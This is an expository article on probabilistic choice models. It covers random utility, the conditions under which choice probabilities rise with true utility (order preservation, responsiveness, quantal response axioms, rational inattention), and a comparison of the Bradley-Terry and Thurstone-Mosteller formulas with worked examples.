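# Reasonable users in choice models: when choice probabilities rise with true utility

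## Noisy choices and the utility behind them

A choice model describes mathematically how likely a person is to pick each of several options. People use these models to infer what others value from their choices, or to predict what they will choose next. For instance, Koyejo recounts in *Human Preference Models* that the economist Daniel McFadden predicted demand for the San Francisco Bay Area's rapid transit system before it was built. The models use probabilities because people choose inconsistently.

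Suppose one person chooses among the same three options, A, B and C, on a hundred separate days. To this person, A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0. The person takes A on 60 days, B on 30 and C on 10, whereas a perfectly consistent chooser would take A every time.

*Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) reviews decades of experiments in which people choose repeatedly between the same gambles. Almost everyone switches at least once, and most people switch often. Forgetfulness cannot fully explain this. In a 2017 experiment by Agranov and Ortoleva, 71 percent of participants gave different answers even though the repetitions came one after another and they had been told the question was the same. People are also inconsistent when more is at stake. A German clearinghouse for university admissions required applicants to submit several rankings of universities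 at the same time and picked one at random to count. About 14 percent submitted rankings that contradicted each other, even where they had nothing to gain from it.

### Menus, choice rules and true utility

A *menu* is the set of options a user (the person choosing) picks from on one occasion. Train's standard textbook, *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation*, sets three requirements for it. The options must be mutually exclusive, so that taking A means not taking B. They must cover everything the user could do, including walking away if that is possible. And there must be a finite number of them.

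A *choice rule* is a function that gives, for each menu, the probability that the user picks each option. The probability of picking A from the full menu is written p(A | {A, B, C}). If the hundred days are a fair guide, this probability is about 0.6 in the example, and those of B and C are about 0.3 and 0.1. A complete choice rule also covers the smaller menus {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C}, and the definition allows any probabilities on these, whatever they are on the full menu. When C is absent, the user could pick A over B nine times in ten or one time in ten. With three options, a choice rule therefore has five free numbers, one for each pair and two for the triple. Ten options make 1,013 menus of two or more, far too many to observe a person choosing repeatedly from each, so some theory has to connect the probabilities on different menus.

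The usual connection is *true utility*, a number for each option that measures how good it is for the user. An option's true utility is the same in every menu, and nobody observes it directly. In the running example, the true utilities are 2, 1 and 0.

Economists have long debated how much of those numbers to take seriously. *Ordinal utility* carries only the ranking, so if A is better than B and B is better than C, the numbers 100, 1 and 0 would do just as well as 2, 1 and 0. *Cardinal utility* also carries the relative sizes of the gaps. Read cardinally, 2, 1 and 0 mean that going from C to B does the user exactly as much good as going from B to A. The numbers 50, 40 and 30 keep those gaps equal, but 100, 1 and 0 do not. The difference matters when choices involve risk, such as a choice between B for certain and a coin flip between A and C. With utilities 2, 1 and 0, the coin flip has an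 average utility of 1, the same as B. With 100, 1 and 0, its average utility is 50, far better than B, even though the ranking of the three options is the same.

### Utility plus noise

If A is the best option, why would the user ever take C? The commonest answer is the *random utility model*. On each occasion the user adds a random amount of noise to the utility of each option and takes the option with the highest total. Write u(i) for the utility of option i and ε(i) for its noise. From a menu S the user then picks

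the option i in S with the largest u(i) + ε(i).

Suppose one morning the noise is −0.7 for A, +0.5 for B and +0.2 for C. The totals are 1.3, 1.5 and 0.2, so the user takes B. The next morning the noise is +0.1, −0.4 and +0.3, the totals are 2.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and the user takes A. The user takes C only if its noise exceeds A's by more than 2 and B's by more than 1 on the same morning, which seldom happens when the noise has the same distribution for all three options. The probability p(i | S) is the share of mornings on which option i has the highest total.

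The idea goes back to the American psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who proposed in 1927 that people pick the option they value most, even though they could not put a number on that value. There is still more than one way to interpret the noise in their choices.

On one reading, choices are noisy because the user varies from one occasion to the next. MIT News' *When it comes to predicting people's preferences* gives the example of someone who normally has coffee in the morning and tea after dinner but occasionally swaps them. The variation may be in the user's tastes or in how the user acts on them. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022) list changing tastes, mistakes, wandering attention and a wish to try something new among the possible causes.

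On the other reading, the noise represents what an observer fails to see, and nothing about the user is random. In Train's setup, some causes of a choice are visible to the researcher and others are not, and together they completely determine the choice. A researcher who knows the price of every lunch but not what the customer ate yesterday can only give odds. The researcher may not even know who the customer is. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) explains that in studies of consumer demand, the probability of choosing one option over another is the share of a population that prefers it, whereas psychologists and experimental economists use it to describe how a single person's choices vary. McFadden's account in Access Magazine starts from the population. Tastes vary from person to person, the cost of each alternative sets a tipping point within that range, and people on either side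 of it choose differently.

The formula is the same whether noise is error or a hidden cause, but the utility u means something different in each case. If noise is error, a user who takes C has made a mistake and would have been better off with A. If noise is a hidden cause, such as yesterday's lunch, C may really have been the best option that day, and u is only an average of values that vary from day to day. If the 60 percent who take A are a share of many different people, A may be worse than B for many of the others. The claim that better options are chosen more often is therefore easiest to state for one person whose noise is error, and it needs more care in the other cases.

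Some researchers doubt that noise is the right word. Agranov and Ortoleva argue that many people vary their choices on purpose, because they are unsure or because they like a mixture, and they found that 29 percent of participants would even pay for a coin flip to decide for them. Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*. The same participants chose repeatedly between pairs of lotteries and, in a separate task, could ask for a random draw between the two. If people switch because they want a mixture, the proportions in the two tasks should match, but they did not. In a further experiment, 56 of 221 participants, about a quarter, paid for a coin flip at least once, which is close to the earlier 29 percent. Both figures count only people who would pay to randomize, and more do so when it is free. In another experiment by Agranov and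 Ortoleva, participants could set the probability of each option themselves, and more than three-quarters chose to randomize in some of the questions. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that some people like to randomize but dispute that this explains everyday inconsistency, and their comparison of the two tasks supports noise as the explanation.

### From choices back to utility

The random utility model predicts choices from utilities, but an observer sees only the choices and has to infer the utilities from them. Often even the choices are sparse. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026) point out in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* that the owner of a shopping site may see which item a visitor clicked but not how the visitor ranks the rest. Experiments can fill the gaps with hypothetical choices, though Koyejo warns that people may not respond well to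 hypotheticals.

More data of the same kind would not settle the matter. Suppose the user chooses between A and B many thousands of times and takes A three-quarters of the time. How much better A is depends on the noise. If the difference between the two noise terms is equally likely to fall anywhere between −2 and 2, A is better by 1, because B wins only when its noise beats A's by more than 1, which happens a quarter of the time. If the difference ranges from −4 to 4, A is better by 2. If the user always knows which option is better but picks the other by mistake a quarter of the time, however much is at stake, A could be better by any amount. A user whom habit pulls towards the worse option could also take A three-quarters of the time even though B is better.

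The first two answers are the same answer in different units. As Train notes, utility has no natural level or scale, so we can add 5 to every utility, or double the utilities and the noise together, without changing any choice. But the slipping hand and the bad habit lead to different conclusions about what the user values, and repeating the choice between A and B can't distinguish them from the ordinary noisy user.

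Larger menus help with some questions, such as whether the noise on two options rises and falls together, as it may when fans of independent films also tend to like foreign ones. According to MIT News, Yeshwanth Cherapanamjeri, Gabriele Farina and two colleagues have proved that rankings of three options can reveal such a connection, but no number of choices between two options can. This result assumes that people maximize utility plus noise, however, and any assumption about the link between utility and choice has to come from something other than the choices.

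Assumptions about how utility affects choice probabilities vary in strength. A strong assumption is a complete formula that converts every utility gap into a probability. If a user chooses A over B three times in four, an observer who trusts the formula can calculate the utility gap between A and B, up to the choice of units. A weaker assumption is only that, within any menu, the better of two options is more likely to be chosen. A user who satisfies this assumption is a *reasonable user*. The observer can then conclude that A is better than B, but not by how much.

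The economist Gérard Debreu proposed an intermediate position in 1958. In the version that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues give, the user chooses a over b with a higher probability than c over d exactly when the utility gap between a and b is larger than the gap between c and d. In the running example, the user picks A over B as often as B over C, since both gaps are 1, and picks A over C more often than either. Debreu's condition doesn't fix the probabilities, but it makes utility cardinal because it compares utility gaps, while a bare direction compares only options.

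Three families of formula are standard at the strong end:

- The *Bradley-Terry* model covers choices between two options and gives each option a strength, to which its chance of winning is proportional; *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) traces it to Ernst Zermelo in 1929, before Bradley and Terry made it popular in the 1950s.
- The *Thurstone-Mosteller* model also covers choices between two options, and derives its probabilities from noise that follows the normal distribution, or bell curve.
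- The *Plackett-Luce* model extends Bradley-Terry to larger menus and to whole rankings: the user picks a first option with probability proportional to strength, then a second from those that remain, and so on down the list, as *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) describes.

All three are random utility models, and they differ in the shape of the noise and in the kind of choice they cover.

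### Why "true" utility is an assumption

Both the formulas and the simpler claim that choice probabilities rise with true utility assume that there is a true utility for choices to reflect. This is a substantial assumption, and it can fail in two ways.

The assumption that each option has a single fixed utility fails if an option's value depends on what else is on the menu. A person who would enjoy B on its own may enjoy it less after passing up A to get it. B then has one utility on the menu {B, C} and another on {A, B, C}. The same problem arises if utilities change over time. The hundred days in the example count as a hundred observations of the same utilities only if A is worth 2 on the last day as well as on the first.

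It also fails, less visibly, if utility is merely a summary of the choices. Suppose a smoker who wants to quit lights a cigarette on eight mornings out of ten. Someone who defines utility as whatever the user chooses most will say that smoking has the higher utility for this person, and can never be wrong. Under that definition, "better options are chosen more often" is true automatically for any choice between two things, so it has no content. It becomes a claim about the world only if smoking can be worse for the smoker even when they usually choose it. Many economists accept the weaker definition and treat utility "as if" it drove choice, without giving the numbers any further meaning. That is often enough for forecasting, but not for learning what is good for the user.

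In studies of perception, an independent standard for judging choices is easy to find. An experimenter who asks which of two lines is longer can measure the lines, and people err more often when the lengths are close. Preferences can't be checked against a measurement like this. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues partly addressed this problem by estimating each participant's utilities from 20 pairs of lotteries and then using the estimates to predict how consistently the same person would choose in 37 other pairs. The utilities therefore come from different questions than the choices they are meant to explain, although estimating them still requires assuming a form for the noise.

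An observer can sometimes tell which of two gambles is better for someone without estimating utility from their choices. For example, anyone who wants a prize does better with a 70 percent chance of it than with a 30 percent chance. Agranov, Healy and Nielsen included questions in which one option was superior in this sense, and had participants answer each question twenty times at once. A sizable fraction still spread their answers over both options, so some of their choices were worse by a standard that doesn't depend on the choices themselves.

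## What makes a user reasonable

A reasonable user is more likely to choose an option the better it is. To put this exactly, write u(i) for the true utility of option i. The user is reasonable if every menu S has a strictly increasing function g_S such that

p(i | S) = g_S(u(i)) for every option i in S,

and the utilities u are the same in every menu. "Strictly increasing" means that a larger input always gives a larger output.

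In the running example, A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. The function for the full menu turns these values into the user's choice probabilities, which are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. When C is absent, the probabilities of A and B have to add up to 1, so the menu {A, B} needs a different function. It might turn 2 into 0.9 and 1 into 0.1, or 2 into 0.51 and 1 into 0.49.

The function g_S is only a compact way to write *order preservation*, the condition that higher utility within a menu means higher choice probability. If g_S exists, it preserves order because it is increasing. Conversely, suppose a user is always more likely to choose the better of two options in a menu, and equally likely to choose equally good ones. Pairing each utility in the menu with its choice probability then gives a strictly increasing function, which serves as g_S. Equally good options need equal probabilities because a function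 gives each utility only one value.

Since the function can differ between menus, a reasonable user may choose carefully from one menu and carelessly from another. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) gives the example of laptops that differ in brand, operating system, speed and storage. They are hard to compare, so people choose between them more randomly. A user who picks the better of two similar laptops 90 percent of the time, but the better of two very different ones only 55 percent of the time, is reasonable in both cases, even if the utility gap is the same.

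The utilities, however, have to stay the same across menus. Suppose a user picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 60 percent of the time. Some set of utilities fits each pair on its own, but fitting all three would require A to be better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. This is impossible, so the user is not reasonable. The cycle violates weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that a user who picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, also picks A over C at least half the time.

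Order preservation uses only ordinal utility. Cubing every utility, or applying any other strictly increasing function, keeps the options in the same order, so a reasonable user is still reasonable. Only g_S changes, because it must first undo the rescaling. The user with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 is therefore just as reasonable if the true utilities are 100, 1 and 0. Rescaling can, however, change the predictions of a formula that uses utility gaps. In the Fechner model, the probability of choosing one option over another is an increasing function of the difference between their utilities. This satisfies Debreu's condition, so changing the utilities from 2, 1 and 0 to 100, 1 and 0 would make the user choose A over B more often than B over C.

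### Responsiveness

*Responsiveness* means that if an option's utility rises while the other utilities stay fixed, the user becomes more likely to choose it. If the options are three lunches and the cook improves the recipe for C, a responsive user becomes more likely to choose C. Unlike order preservation, which compares two options in the same situation, responsiveness compares the same option before and after a change. To check it, we need to know how the user would choose in both cases, so the choice rule has to give probabilities for every set of utilities the options might have.

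The two conditions sound alike, but a user can satisfy either one without the other.

A *rank-only user* picks the best option 60 percent of the time, the middle one 30 percent and the worst 10 percent, however large the gaps between them are. This user preserves order but is not responsive, because most improvements to an option don't change its probability. If the cook improves C from 0 to 0.9, C is still the worst lunch, and the user still picks it 10 percent of the time. At 1.1, C is better than B, and its probability jumps to 30 percent. (At exactly 1, B and C are equally good, and each has a probability of 20 percent.)

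A *default-weighted user* has the opposite problem. This user notices every improvement but starts out with a bias. Under the plain *logit* rule, an option's probability is proportional to e^u(i), where e is about 2.718. The default-weighted user multiplies each of these terms by a fixed weight w(i):

p(i | S) = w(i)·e^u(i) / (the sum of w(j)·e^u(j) over all options j in S).

Let the weights be 0.1 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.1 for C, with utilities 2, 1 and 0 as before. A's term is 0.1 × 7.39 = 0.74, B's is 0.8 × 2.72 = 2.17, and C's is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Dividing each by their sum, 3.01, gives about 25 percent for A, 72 percent for B and 3 percent for C.

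If the utility of A, B or C rises, its term grows and so does its probability, so the rule is responsive. For example, A would reach 47 percent at a utility of 3. But the rule does not preserve order, because the user takes B almost three times as often as A even though A is better. B's weight is eight times A's, which has the same effect as adding 2.08 (the natural logarithm of 8) to B's utility. The user therefore takes A more often than B only if A's utility is more than 2.08 higher.

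### Rational inattention

Rational behavior can produce these weights, even though they look like a simple bias. In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, Matějka and McKay study a user who does not know how good the options are today and can only find out through effort. The user begins with beliefs about how good each option tends to be, decides what to investigate and how thoroughly, and then takes the option that looks best. The effort required is proportional to how much the investigation reduces the user's uncertainty, roughly as if each yes-or-no question took the same effort.

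Matějka and McKay proved that the best strategy leads to the weighted logit formula, with u(i)/λ in place of u(i). Here λ is the amount of utility the user gives up for each unit of information. The weight w(i) is the probability that the user takes option i, averaged over all the situations that the user considers possible before learning anything about today.

Suppose a user chooses between A and B every day. B is better by 1 on 70 percent of days and A is better by 1 on the other 30 percent. The user knows these odds but not which option is better today. If λ is 1, the formula implies that the user should investigate only a little. The user then takes B on 97 percent of the days when B is better, but also on 84 percent of the days when A is better, which violates order preservation on those days. Investigating more would prevent some of these mistakes, but the benefit would not justify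 the effort, so a user can be rational and still be "unreasonable" in this technical sense.

The weights depend on the user's beliefs and on how much effort it takes to get information, but not on how good the options actually are. When getting information takes no effort, the user always takes the best option. When it takes enough effort, the user takes whatever looked best beforehand. If the options look the same beforehand, their weights are equal and cancel out, leaving the plain logit rule, which gives better options higher probabilities. An inattentive user is therefore reasonable when choosing between unfamiliar options that look alike, but may not be when one option is an old favorite.

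However, the old favorite must have some chance of being the better choice. In Matějka and McKay's model, the user never chooses an option that is worse than another option in every situation they consider possible. *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics* (Engh, 2025) relaxes this by making the options themselves hard to identify. Choices then lean towards characteristics that are common among the options, and the user can end up with an inferior outcome without meaning to.

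### When responsiveness implies order preservation

The default-weighted user favors B because it is B. Without this kind of favoritism, responsiveness comes close to guaranteeing order preservation.

A choice rule is *label-free* if it depends only on the utilities in the menu, not on which option has which utility. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, give an example with three options worth 1, 2 and 3, which a player chooses with probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Under a label-free rule, rearranging the utilities among the options rearranges the probabilities in the same way.

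Suppose a choice rule is label-free and responsive, and no option becomes more likely when a rival improves. Then the rule preserves order.

To prove this, we take two options i and j from the same menu, with u(i) greater than u(j). We raise the utility of j until it equals u(i), keep everything else fixed, and write p′ for the new probabilities.

1. A rival of i has improved, so i has not become more likely: p(i) ≥ p′(i).
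2. Options i and j now have the same utility, so swapping them changes nothing, and a label-free rule gives them the same probability: p′(i) = p′(j).
3. Option j has improved, so by responsiveness it has become more likely: p′(j) > p(j).

Together these give

p(i) ≥ p′(i) = p′(j) > p(j),

so the user was more likely to choose i than j before the change. For a plain logit user with utilities 2, 1 and 0, A starts at 67 percent and B at 24 percent. When B rises to 2, both are at 47 percent.

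The assumption about rivals holds automatically in a menu of two, since one option can gain only what the other loses, but it can fail in a menu of three. Suppose B is worse than A, yet the user takes A 37 percent of the time, B 43 percent and C 20 percent. B then improves until it is as good as A, and A and B both rise to 48 percent while C falls to 4 percent. This violates neither responsiveness nor label-freedom, because B gained from its own improvement and the two equal options have equal probabilities. But A gained more than B did, which is how B could start out ahead despite being worse.

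This never happens in a random utility model. When a rival's utility rises, the rival's total is the highest on more occasions, and no other option wins where it would previously have lost. A random utility model therefore preserves order if it is label-free and responsive. Goeree and colleagues prove that such a model is label-free if its noise terms are *interchangeable*, meaning that swapping the noise of any two options leaves the joint distribution the same. The simplest case is independent noise with the same distribution for every option. Correlated noise can also qualify, such as normal noise with the same mean and variance for every option and the same correlation between every pair.

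### The axioms of regular quantal response

The closest established definition of a reasonable user comes from game theory. Game theorists traditionally assume that each player makes a best response to what the others do. A *quantal response function* replaces the best response with probabilities: given the expected payoff of each action, it specifies how likely the player is to take each one. Goeree and colleagues call such a function *regular* if it satisfies four axioms:

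- **Interiority:** every option has a probability above zero.
- **Continuity:** the probabilities change smoothly as the payoffs change, without jumps.
- **Responsiveness:** raising one option's payoff, with the others fixed, raises its probability.
- **Monotonicity:** an option with a higher payoff has a higher probability than an option with a lower payoff.

Monotonicity is order preservation with payoffs in place of true utilities. It applies only to options with different payoffs, but together with continuity it implies that options with equal payoffs have equal choice probabilities. Suppose two options had the same payoff and the player chose one more often. If the less popular option improved by a tiny amount, monotonicity would make it the more popular one. The choice probabilities would then have to jump, which contradicts continuity.

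A user who satisfies all four axioms is therefore reasonable, but many reasonable users violate at least one. The rank-only user violates continuity and responsiveness. The default-weighted user violates only monotonicity.

Goeree and colleagues defend monotonicity as a weak form of rational choice and regard violations as a weak form of "anti-rationality". Matějka and McKay's user is a counterexample, violating monotonicity while making the best use of information that takes effort to acquire. Monotonicity is also the axiom that a random utility model can most easily violate. The other three axioms hold for any noise that has a smooth density and can take any value. If the noise is bounded, interiority and responsiveness hold only in a weaker form. For instance, if the difference between two noise terms always lies between −2 and 2, the user never chooses an option that is worse by 3, and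 improving that option by half a unit does not change the choice probabilities.

A regular rule does not have to come from a random utility model. Goeree and colleagues construct one for three options in which each option's probability is proportional to e^u(i) / (1 + the sum of the squares of the other two utilities). They prove that it satisfies all four axioms, yet an option can gain when a rival improves. If the first option is worth 1 and the second is worth 0, raising the third from −1 to −0.5 raises the first option's probability from about 72 to 74 percent. The third option also gains slightly, and the second loses. Combined with the proof's other conditions, the assumption that an option never gains when a rival improves guarantees that a rule preserves order, but a rule can preserve order without it.

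Choices from a single situation cannot distinguish a regular user from a merely reasonable one, because continuity and responsiveness both concern what would happen if the payoffs were different. *Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games* (Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 result by Goeree and Philippos Louis that, within any one game, researchers can test only one restriction on behavior, a version of monotonicity.

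### Strict and weak versions

The definition of a reasonable user is strict: the better option has to be more likely. A weak version of order preservation requires only that the better option is never less likely. The difference affects some of the simplest kinds of user:

- The *perfect maximizer* always takes the best option.
- The *coin-flipper* gives every option the same probability.
- The *constant-error user* takes the best option except at a fixed error rate, and then picks at random among the others. Here the error rate is one in four.

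The table compares them with the users above, assuming that in menus of two, the rank-only user also favors the better option and the default-weighted user keeps the same weights.

| User | Percentages for A, B and C | Order preservation in menus of two | Order preservation on the full menu | Responsive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logit | 67, 24, 9 | strict | strict | yes |
| Rank-only | 60, 30, 10 | strict | strict | no |
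| Constant-error | 75, 12.5, 12.5 | strict | weak | no |
| Perfect maximizer | 100, 0, 0 | strict | weak | no |
| Coin-flipper | 33, 33, 33 | weak | weak | no |
| Default-weighted | 25, 72, 3 | fails | fails | yes |

The perfect maximizer is not reasonable under the strict definition. On the full menu, B and C both have probability zero, so we cannot tell from these choices that B is better. But a user can come very close to perfect maximization and still be reasonable. If we multiply the plain logit user's utilities by ten, the user takes A more than 99.99 percent of the time but still takes B about 22,000 times as often as C.

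The constant-error user is reasonable in menus of two as long as the error rate is below one half. With three options, the user mistakenly chooses B and C equally often, and so no longer distinguishes between them. If the user chose B 15 percent of the time and C 10 percent, they would satisfy the strict version on the full menu too. Economists call errors that don't depend on payoffs *trembles*. Goeree and colleagues mention that David Harless and Colin Camerer used them in 1994 to analyze experiments on choice under risk, while other researchers assumed that mistakes that lose more payoff are rarer.

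Software agents that learn from rewards often follow a similar rule, "epsilon-greedy", under which they usually take the best action and occasionally pick one at random. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, points out that adding an irrelevant action distorts the agent's relative preferences between the others. The constant-error user shows the same effect, taking B three times as often as C when only those two are available, but equally often when A is added.

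The weak version admits the perfect maximizer and the constant-error user, but it also admits a user who flips a coin regardless of what the options are worth. Under the strict version, an observer who sees someone choose A and B equally often can conclude that they are equally good. Under the weak version, either option could be better, or they could be equal.

Game theorists often accept this drawback in order to include perfect maximizers. Sandomirskiy and colleagues want their condition to cover Nash equilibrium, in which every player makes a best response to the others. They therefore require only that an action with a strictly higher expected payoff be at least as likely as one with a lower payoff. They don't restrict choices between actions with equal expected payoffs, because a player in a Nash equilibrium who is indifferent between two actions may choose either one more often.

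### Names for the condition

"Reasonable user" is not a standard term. Goeree and colleagues write that monotonicity "seems quite reasonable", but they are describing the axiom, not a type of person. Several fields have their own names for order preservation or something close to it.

The established name for reasonableness in choices between two options is *weak utility*. It is the broadest of three nested classes in *Is Complexity the Problem?*. The narrower classes, moderate utility and simple scalability, add restrictions on how strongly the user favors the better option.

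For larger menus, most names are variations on "monotonicity". Pitis calls the strict condition "policy monotonicity" and considers it a minimal requirement of rationality. In *Rank-dependent choice equilibrium*, Goeree, Holt and colleagues (2019) separate order preservation from the other three axioms. They build a theory of games on it alone, in which each player's choice probabilities have the same ranking as the expected payoffs.

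Sandomirskiy and colleagues call their weak condition "expectation-monotonicity". They also define "distribution-monotonicity", which applies only when one action is superior to another in a specific sense: for every payoff level, it is at least as likely to exceed that level, and for some level it is more likely. A 70 percent chance of a prize is superior in this sense to a 30 percent chance of the same prize. Neither B for certain nor a coin flip between A and C is superior to the other in this sense, so the user may favor either.

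Cyclic monotonicity is a different condition with a similar name. Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2018) use it in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* to test whether players' behavior fits a random utility model. When the utilities of a fixed set of options change, each option has a change in utility and a change in probability. The condition requires that the products of these two changes, added up over all options, are not negative in total. It sets similar requirements for sequences of three or more sets of utilities. If one option's utility rises and the others stay the same, that option must not become less likely, which is a weak form of responsiveness. Cyclic monotonicity does not imply order preservation. The default-weighted user satisfies it but still takes B almost three times as often as A.

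## Choosing between two options: Bradley-Terry and Thurstone-Mosteller

A reasonable user picks the better of two options more than half the time, but the definition doesn't specify how much more. The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone-Mosteller models each give a formula for the probability of picking the better option. They were developed for different problems, but they have the same structure and produce nearly the same probabilities.

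### Thurstone's fluctuating impressions

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone set out to measure qualities that no instrument can measure, such as the excellence of a handwriting sample. An observer who compares the same two samples many times does not always pick the same one. Thurstone concluded that each sample makes a slightly different impression every time, and that the observer picks whichever makes the better impression at the time.

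This is a random utility model with normally distributed noise. Suppose the noise has the same variance, σ², for every option and the same correlation, ρ, for every pair. Write p(i over j) for the probability that the user picks i from the menu {i, j}. The formula then follows in three steps:

1. The user picks i when u(i) + ε(i) is greater than u(j) + ε(j), which means that ε(j) − ε(i) is less than u(i) − u(j).
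2. The difference between two such noise terms is also normal, with mean zero and variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). Call its standard deviation s.
3. Therefore p(i over j) = Φ((u(i) − u(j)) / s), where Φ(x) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1 falls below x.

If the noise terms are independent and each has variance 1, s is the square root of 2, about 1.414. In the running example, where A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0, the user picks A over B with probability Φ(1/1.414), or 76.0 percent. The user picks B over C with the same probability, because the gap is also 1. The gap between A and C is 2, so the user picks A over C 92.1 percent of the time.

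Thurstone used the formula in reverse, to calculate gaps from percentages. In the most general of the five cases of his law, each pair of options can have its own correlation, so every new pair adds another unknown and the observer can never solve for the utilities. Case V, the simplest, assumes that all options have equally variable noise and that the correlations are zero. The gap is then 1.4142 times x, where x is the normal-table value for the observed percentage. For 76 percent, x is about 0.707, so the gap is 1. Thurstone considered this case good enough for "rather coarse scaling".

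Mosteller (1951), in *Remarks on the method of paired comparisons*, showed that the correlations don't have to be zero, as long as they are the same for every pair. This matters because someone who reads two handwriting samples in a generous mood will think better of both, which makes the two judgments correlated. An equal correlation only changes s, and the observer has to choose a unit for utility anyway. Mosteller noted that earlier researchers had stated that their items were uncorrelated, but nothing in their calculations depended on it.

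He also pointed out that the worse option has to win some of the time if the scale is to show more than a ranking. In this model, an observer infers how far apart two options are from how often the user picks the worse one, so a user who always picked A over B and B over C would reveal only the order of the three options.

Thurstone justified the assumption of normal noise by the way he defined the scale. A quality like excellence has no natural units, so he spaced the scale to make the impressions of a given sample form a bell curve. This is always possible for a single sample, but when several samples overlap, the same spacing has to work for all of them, and there may be no spacing that does. Thurstone suggested testing other shapes, and said he had settled on the bell curve because its results agreed closely with the experimental data.

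### Strengths in chess and in tasting

Zermelo's problem was to rate chess players in tournaments where some pairs had played each other more often than others. He gave each player a positive strength v and assumed that

p(i over j) = v(i) / (v(i) + v(j)).

A player's probability of winning is their strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. A player of strength 3 therefore beats a player of strength 1 three times in four, and a player of strength 60 beats one of strength 20 equally often, since only the ratio matters. As Glickman notes in *Introductory note to 1928*, Zermelo asserted this formula without deriving it. The chess rating system that Arpad Elo later developed, which the World Chess Federation still uses, is based on the same formula.

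Bradley and Terry arrived at it independently through research on taste. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, explains that people judge tastes and smells more easily with only a few samples at a time, because their senses tire. In one example from the 1952 paper, two tasters compare roast pork from pigs on three diets. With only two samples, a taster picks the first with some probability and the second otherwise, and these two probabilities can serve as measures of the samples' worth. Bradley calls the step from two samples to many "heuristic".

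To compare this formula with Thurstone's, we need utilities instead of strengths. Let u(i) be the natural logarithm of v(i), so that v(i) = e^u(i). Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by v(i) gives

p(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(i) − u(j))).

This is the *logistic* function of the utility gap, and it is the plain logit rule from the previous section applied to a menu of two. The probability of choosing i is 73.1 percent when the gap is 1 and 88.1 percent when it is 2. Equivalently, the odds of choosing i over j are e raised to the gap, so each extra unit of utility for i multiplies the odds by about 2.72.

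### The same formula from Gumbel noise

A random utility model leads to the Bradley-Terry formula if each option has independent noise that follows a *Gumbel distribution*, a lopsided bell curve with its longer tail on the right. The probability that the noise is at most x is exp(−e^−x). Neither Zermelo nor Bradley and Terry started from noise when they arrived at the formula.

1. Option i's total, u(i) + ε(i), is at most x with probability exp(−v(i)·e^−x), where v(i) = e^u(i) as before.
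2. Because the noise is independent, we multiply to find the probability that both totals are at most x, which is exp(−(v(i) + v(j))·e^−x).
3. The probability density for option i having the higher total, at exactly x, is v(i)·e^−x·exp(−(v(i) + v(j))·e^−x). For option j it is the same expression with v(j) in place of the first v(i).
4. Wherever the higher total falls, then, the odds that it belongs to i are v(i) to v(j). The overall probability of choosing i is therefore v(i) / (v(i) + v(j)).

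*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) describes a 1967 argument by W. A. Thompson and Singh about how each kind of noise could arise. Suppose that an impression is built from many small independent stimuli. If the impression is their average, it is approximately normal, and choices follow Thurstone-Mosteller. If it is the strongest single stimulus, it follows a Gumbel distribution for many kinds of stimuli, and choices follow Bradley-Terry.

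However, observing choices between two options does not confirm that the noise is Gumbel. Hamilton and colleagues also derive Bradley-Terry from impressions that follow exponential distributions, with the strengths as their means. On the utility scale, this is equivalent to reversed Gumbel noise, with the long tail on the left. Both kinds of noise give the same choice probabilities for two options, because the noise affects them only through the difference between the two noise terms, which has the same distribution in either case.

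### One form, two curves

Both models have the form

p(i over j) = F(u(i) − u(j)),

where F is strictly increasing and F(x) + F(−x) = 1. The second condition ensures that the two probabilities add up to 1, and it implies that F(0) = 1/2. F is called the *link function*. It is logistic for Bradley-Terry and normal for Thurstone-Mosteller.

Every model of this form is order-preserving and responsive:

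- If u(i) > u(j), then p(i over j) = F(u(i) − u(j)) > F(0) = 1/2, so the user picks i more often than j.
- If u(i) rises while u(j) stays the same, the gap u(i) − u(j) rises, and so does F(u(i) − u(j)).

Two equally good options are each chosen with probability one half, so the user is reasonable in every menu of two. The proof does not depend on the shape of F, so it also works for any other strictly increasing link function.

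At a gap of 1, the Bradley-Terry user chooses the better option 73.1% of the time, and the Thurstone-Mosteller user 76.0%. Most of this difference arises because the Gumbel noise above has a variance of about 1.64, compared with 1 for the normal noise. To compare the shapes of the curves, we have to adjust the normal noise first, and there are several ways to do it.

Matching the variances means setting s, the standard deviation of the noise difference, to about 1.81. According to John D. Cook's *Normal approximation to logistic distribution* (2010), the two curves then differ by at most 0.022, and by at most 0.017 if s is 1.6. Camilli's *Origin of the Scaling Constant d = 1.7 in Item Response Theory* (1994) recounts that 1.702 minimizes the largest difference. That difference is then just under 0.01, or one percentage point. The last column of the table uses s = 1.702.

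| Utility gap | Bradley-Terry (%) | Thurstone-Mosteller, variance 1 per option (%) | Thurstone-Mosteller, rescaled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62.2 | 63.8 | 61.6 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 76.0 | 72.2 |
| 2 | 88.1 | 92.1 | 88.0 |
| 3 | 95.3 | 98.3 | 96.1 |
| 4 | 98.2 | 99.8 | 99.1 |
| 6 | 99.75 | 99.999 | 99.98 |

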